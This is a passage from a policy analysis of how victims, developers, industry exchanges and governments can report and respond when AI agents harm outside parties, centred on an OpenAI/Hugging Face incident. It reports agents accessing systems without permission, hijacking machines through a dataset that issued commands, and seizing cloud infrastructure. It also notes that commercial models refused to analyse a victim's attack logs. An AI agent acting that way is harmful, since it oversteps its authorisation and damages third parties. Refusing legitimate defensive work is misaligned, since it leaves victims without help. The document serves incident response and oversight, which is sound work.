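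How fast the developer should act depends on who else needs the agent. Pausing a test wastes some time and computing power, so a developer can do it on little evidence. Suspending a customer's agent might stop a clinic from taking bookings. In that case, the developer could start by blocking only the commands aimed at the website whose operator complained, and suspend the whole account once it has confirmed the harm in its logs.

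### Notice to the affected party

The most detailed proposal for outbound notice is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft of it on August 4, 2026. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would have to disclose when an AI system accesses someone else's system without authorisation or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses and any agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission.

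Cybersecurity Dive gives one further deadline, for customers, which makes the full timetable:

- Affected organisations hear as soon as possible.
- Customers hear within 72 hours if there is a credible exposure of data.
- SAFE receives a confidential report within four business days.
- The public gets a preliminary report within 30 days, where appropriate.
- An update on repairs follows within 90 days.

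Members would preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. They would have to report an incident even if the target was believed to be simulated, so the duty would cover the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July.

The duty to notify would begin only once a company knew what its agent had done. Anthropic took up to three months to find the break-ins, then began contacting the victims within days. A notice rule can't shorten the time to detection unless it also requires companies to look for harm done by their agents.

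The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants compulsory disclosure centred on agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. The security company Luta Security argues that government evaluators, as well as AI labs, need to be able to notify affected parties. This is sensible because in the UK institute's test, the evaluator held the evidence and the developer did not. OpenAI has a looser plan to settle who decides on notices to affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves the company to judge when notice is appropriate.

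A genuine notice from a developer can also look like a scam, since the company may hear from a stranger who says an AI has broken into its database, attaches a few of the company's passwords and urges it to act at once. The recipient should find the developer's phone number independently and call it, so the developer needs someone who can confirm the notice. The staff who answer urgent complaints could also do this.

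### One report to many companies

A victim that doesn't know whose agent caused the harm needs a clearing house, which would pass a single report to every company that might recognise the agent. FLARE-AI offers something similar for reports of flaws. For live incidents, two existing groups each have about half of the members that such a clearing house would need.

Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, which are AI developers, agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first stage, and they may use what they receive to detect threats and prepare for incidents. Hugging Face, an affected organisation, was not a member. The threats the agreement covers are attempts to break into or manipulate the models, so it covers damage that a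 model does to an outside party poorly, if at all. The Forum plans to add other frontier AI companies and to explore sharing with governments.

SAFE would be open to organisations that AI agents could harm. Hugging Face helped to write the draft, and cloud companies, tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could take part. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that no single vendor would control the group's findings. However, OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance when it published the draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If Hugging Face had sent a report to an exchange with that membership, it would not have reached the one company that needed it.

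SAFE is also mainly a system for learning from incidents. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that it follows NASA's reporting system for aviation, and he compared the software around an AI model to a flight recorder. Investigators read a flight recorder after a crash, so a deadline of four business days is adequate for this kind of learning.

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which the major model and cloud companies would work together to detect and disrupt attacking agents. A common alert format would help recipients act quickly. Members could switch off a model or a rented machine, which could help a victim while an attack is under way. The proposal is one sentence long and leaves open who could send an alert, how anyone would verify it and how soon members would have to respond.

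### Governments

A public agency could accept reports from people who can't join an industry group, but most government proposals concern what developers should tell the state.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, propose requiring reports on a much wider range of incidents than existing state laws cover, including those involving unreleased models. A developer busy with repairs could send a simple notice first and the details later. Agencies would have powers to investigate and could pass warnings to vulnerable companies. Arnold and Llerena also think that many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may allow relaxed reporting deadlines. Relaxed deadlines are reasonable if the aim is better policy, but a slow report would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which were still attacking systems six days after Hugging Face had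 shut them out.

Covino and colleagues want federal and state agencies to be better at receiving and verifying reports. CISA's existing form for security incidents shows how hard it is to do this for ordinary victims. Longpre and colleagues counted 18 to 20 compulsory fields, and the form does not allow anonymous reports. Asking for a name is a fair way to discourage false reports, but a shop owner with a broken checkout may give up well before finishing the form.

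The White House has so far done little for victims. A June 2026 executive order includes an AI cybersecurity clearing house, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, but a central aim of the order is to let the government examine powerful models before their release. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration's new AI framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. That report relies on unnamed sources because the White House planned to keep the framework secret.

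Later that month, six AI companies signed the White House Accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

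These commitments concern how companies supervise themselves. They don't give victims anyone to contact or require companies to warn them. The auditors could still ask how quickly a developer answers outside complaints, and the January standards could require an answer. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding.

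### Reports filed by other agents

Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could report harm done by other agents. An agent that deals with hundreds of others may encounter problems that no person is watching for, and it could report the exact messages and times within seconds. Chan and colleagues use "incident" as Wei and Heim do in their 2024 work on reporting systems. They note that that work and other earlier proposals did not focus on agents as a source of information.

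The UK institute's test gives a rough idea of how this could work. When the student asked about the malware, Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, examined it, very probably while the attack was still going on. If Claude had been able to forward the code to Anthropic with the student's permission, the company might have recognised its model's work before the institute's alarm went off.

Agents can also write convincing false reports in enormous numbers, and an attacker could use them to distract investigators from a real incident. Chan and colleagues propose linking each agent to a person or company accountable for its actions, which would make it harder to flood a channel with anonymous reports. They also raise the possibility of requiring proof that a human is behind each report, although this would make reporting much slower. Reports also need someone to act on them. When they wrote in 2025,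 some civil society groups accepted broad reports of AI incidents, but no mechanism committed governments or companies to respond.

### Would a clearing house have helped Hugging Face?

In mid-July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that the other was investigating the same agents. A clearing house would have helped only if OpenAI could have found the right records from a report that named no suspect.

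Hugging Face had useful details for such a report. The agents controlled its machines through a public dataset on its own platform. Every five seconds, a program on each hijacked machine fetched a file of commands from the dataset, ran any new ones and uploaded the results. The dataset's name, and probably some of the commands, should have been in OpenAI's records of the test. Hugging Face's investigation also found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the outside storage account. Each developer could have searched its own records for this exact text.

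Network addresses would have been less useful, because they would have led first to the hijacked application at Modal, which Willison says was the agents' base for the whole campaign. An exchange that included cloud companies might still have helped, because Modal could have shut down the application while the developers searched.

The table assumes that OpenAI would have found a match within 24 hours of receiving a report. The companies actually made the link on July 20.

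| When the report reaches OpenAI | Link made | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, July 11, the earliest possible detection | July 12 | 8 |
| Monday, July 13, when Hugging Face ended the intrusion | July 14 | 6 |
| Thursday, July 16, with the public announcement | July 17 | 3 |
| Friday, July 17, four business days after July 13 | July 18 | 2 |

The last three days would have been the easiest to save, because Hugging Face had analysed its logs and extracted the technical traces of the attack by July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day anyway to ask about its own data. Saving another three days is plausible, since the analysis took only hours, but Hugging Face has not said when it had a model that could do the work. It is unlikely that Hugging Face could have reported the attack on the Saturday, because it would have had to detect, understand and describe it within a day.

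SAFE's timetable might not have saved any time, even if OpenAI had been a member. A report sent at the deadline would have arrived on Friday, July 17. If OpenAI had taken one business day to search, it would have found the match on Monday, July 20, the same day the companies made the link without any exchange.

An earlier link would not have undone the damage at Hugging Face, which had already locked the agents out. OpenAI might have benefited most, because a link by July 17 would have given its staff time to stop the agents before they took over part of its cloud infrastructure on July 19. The outside users whose exposed credentials the agents had used could also have replaced those credentials sooner.

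These estimates assume that OpenAI would have searched its test runs as well as its customers' accounts, and taken the result seriously. A company's report of an actual intrusion would have been harder to dismiss than the June 27 alert, but whoever read it would still have had to understand it.

### Objections

The developer could catch the crudest false reports from competitors by checking its logs, but a competitor could also lure the agent to its website and then complain about a real visit. The logs therefore have to show harm, such as 300 requests a minute, and not just that the agent visited. Initially blocking the agent only from the complainant's website also limits what a false report can achieve.

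Protecting customers' confidentiality is a harder problem for a clearing house. A victim's logs may contain passwords and personal data, and sending them to a dozen companies would expose that data further. The victim can remove much of this risk by first cancelling the stolen passwords, which the companies can still use to identify the thief's files. For example, credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced helped to confirm its link with OpenAI.

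The victim can also send a fingerprint in place of the password, a short code that software calculates from a piece of text. Each developer would calculate the fingerprints of the passwords in its own logs, look for the same code, and reveal only whether it had found a match, so it would not have to share other customers' data. Working backwards from the fingerprint to a long random password is impractical, but a computer can recover a ten-digit telephone number by trying all ten billion possibilities.

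Companies may keep quiet because they fear lawsuits, and SAFE offers them no formal protection. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies, but this is weak reassurance because the developers with the most to disclose had not joined the alliance.

According to a comparison by the AI company TinyFish, pilots report to NASA rather than to their regulator, and the regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. The protection excludes accidents, so this model suits near misses but not cases where an agent has already damaged somebody's business. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies pool their reports with the names removed. This would help researchers and regulators, but a victim who wants compensation needs to know whose agent caused the harm. An incident may therefore need both an anonymous report for the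 industry and a named one for the victim.

Many small organisations will need to do this paperwork and would struggle with it. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that every organisation that gives agents passwords and network access can harm suppliers, partners and strangers. A toy retailer with eight employees can't staff a telephone overnight. If it rents its model from a developer that can, the developer can suspend the agent and work out the details with the retailer in the morning. Arnold and Llerena's approach to written reports, a short notice followed by a fuller account when things are calmer, would also work for small companies.

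Open-weight models are the hardest case, because no vendor can switch them off and a victim may not know that the agent uses one. A good clearing house would therefore send the first alert to both cloud companies and model developers, which Covino and colleagues' exchange could do because both would be members. The cloud company can stop an agent that runs on a rented machine, but if the agent runs on a home computer, the remaining options are the internet provider and the police. Chan and colleagues list who should respond to such incidents as a question that still needs research.

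### Help for victims

A victim needs evidence to report an agent, and may need an AI model to find that evidence in time. After commercial models refused to read its attack logs, Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before an incident. This is good advice, but a small company could not follow it.

Covino and colleagues recommend a federal strategy to give government agencies, their contractors and operators of critical infrastructure access to the models that are best at cybersecurity. They also want public investment in defensive tools. Most of the victims described so far would not qualify for this access. Victims need help on the day of the attack, but Hugging Face joined OpenAI's access programme only after the incident.

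With wider access, an attacker could pose as a victim to obtain a model without safety filters. An incident-response company or the clearing house could instead hold the access and read the logs on the victim's behalf, so an impostor would receive only a written analysis. Using an independent company also avoids the risk that a victim, by sending its logs to a commercial developer, gives evidence and working passwords to the company whose agent attacked it.

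Some victims mainly want their data back. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", systems that cancel or reverse what an agent has done, much as a bank can cancel a fraudulent payment. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works this way. The administrators of a messaging system for agents could also withdraw a harmful message before it reached more agents. Rollbacks can't reverse physical harm or make stolen information, such as a customer list, secret again.

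Rollbacks might also make operators careless, because they have less reason to watch their agents if somebody else will repair the damage. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay an insurance premium or part of the cost. The agent's operator should pay these charges, because a shop whose records were deleted by a stranger's agent never chose to take the risk.
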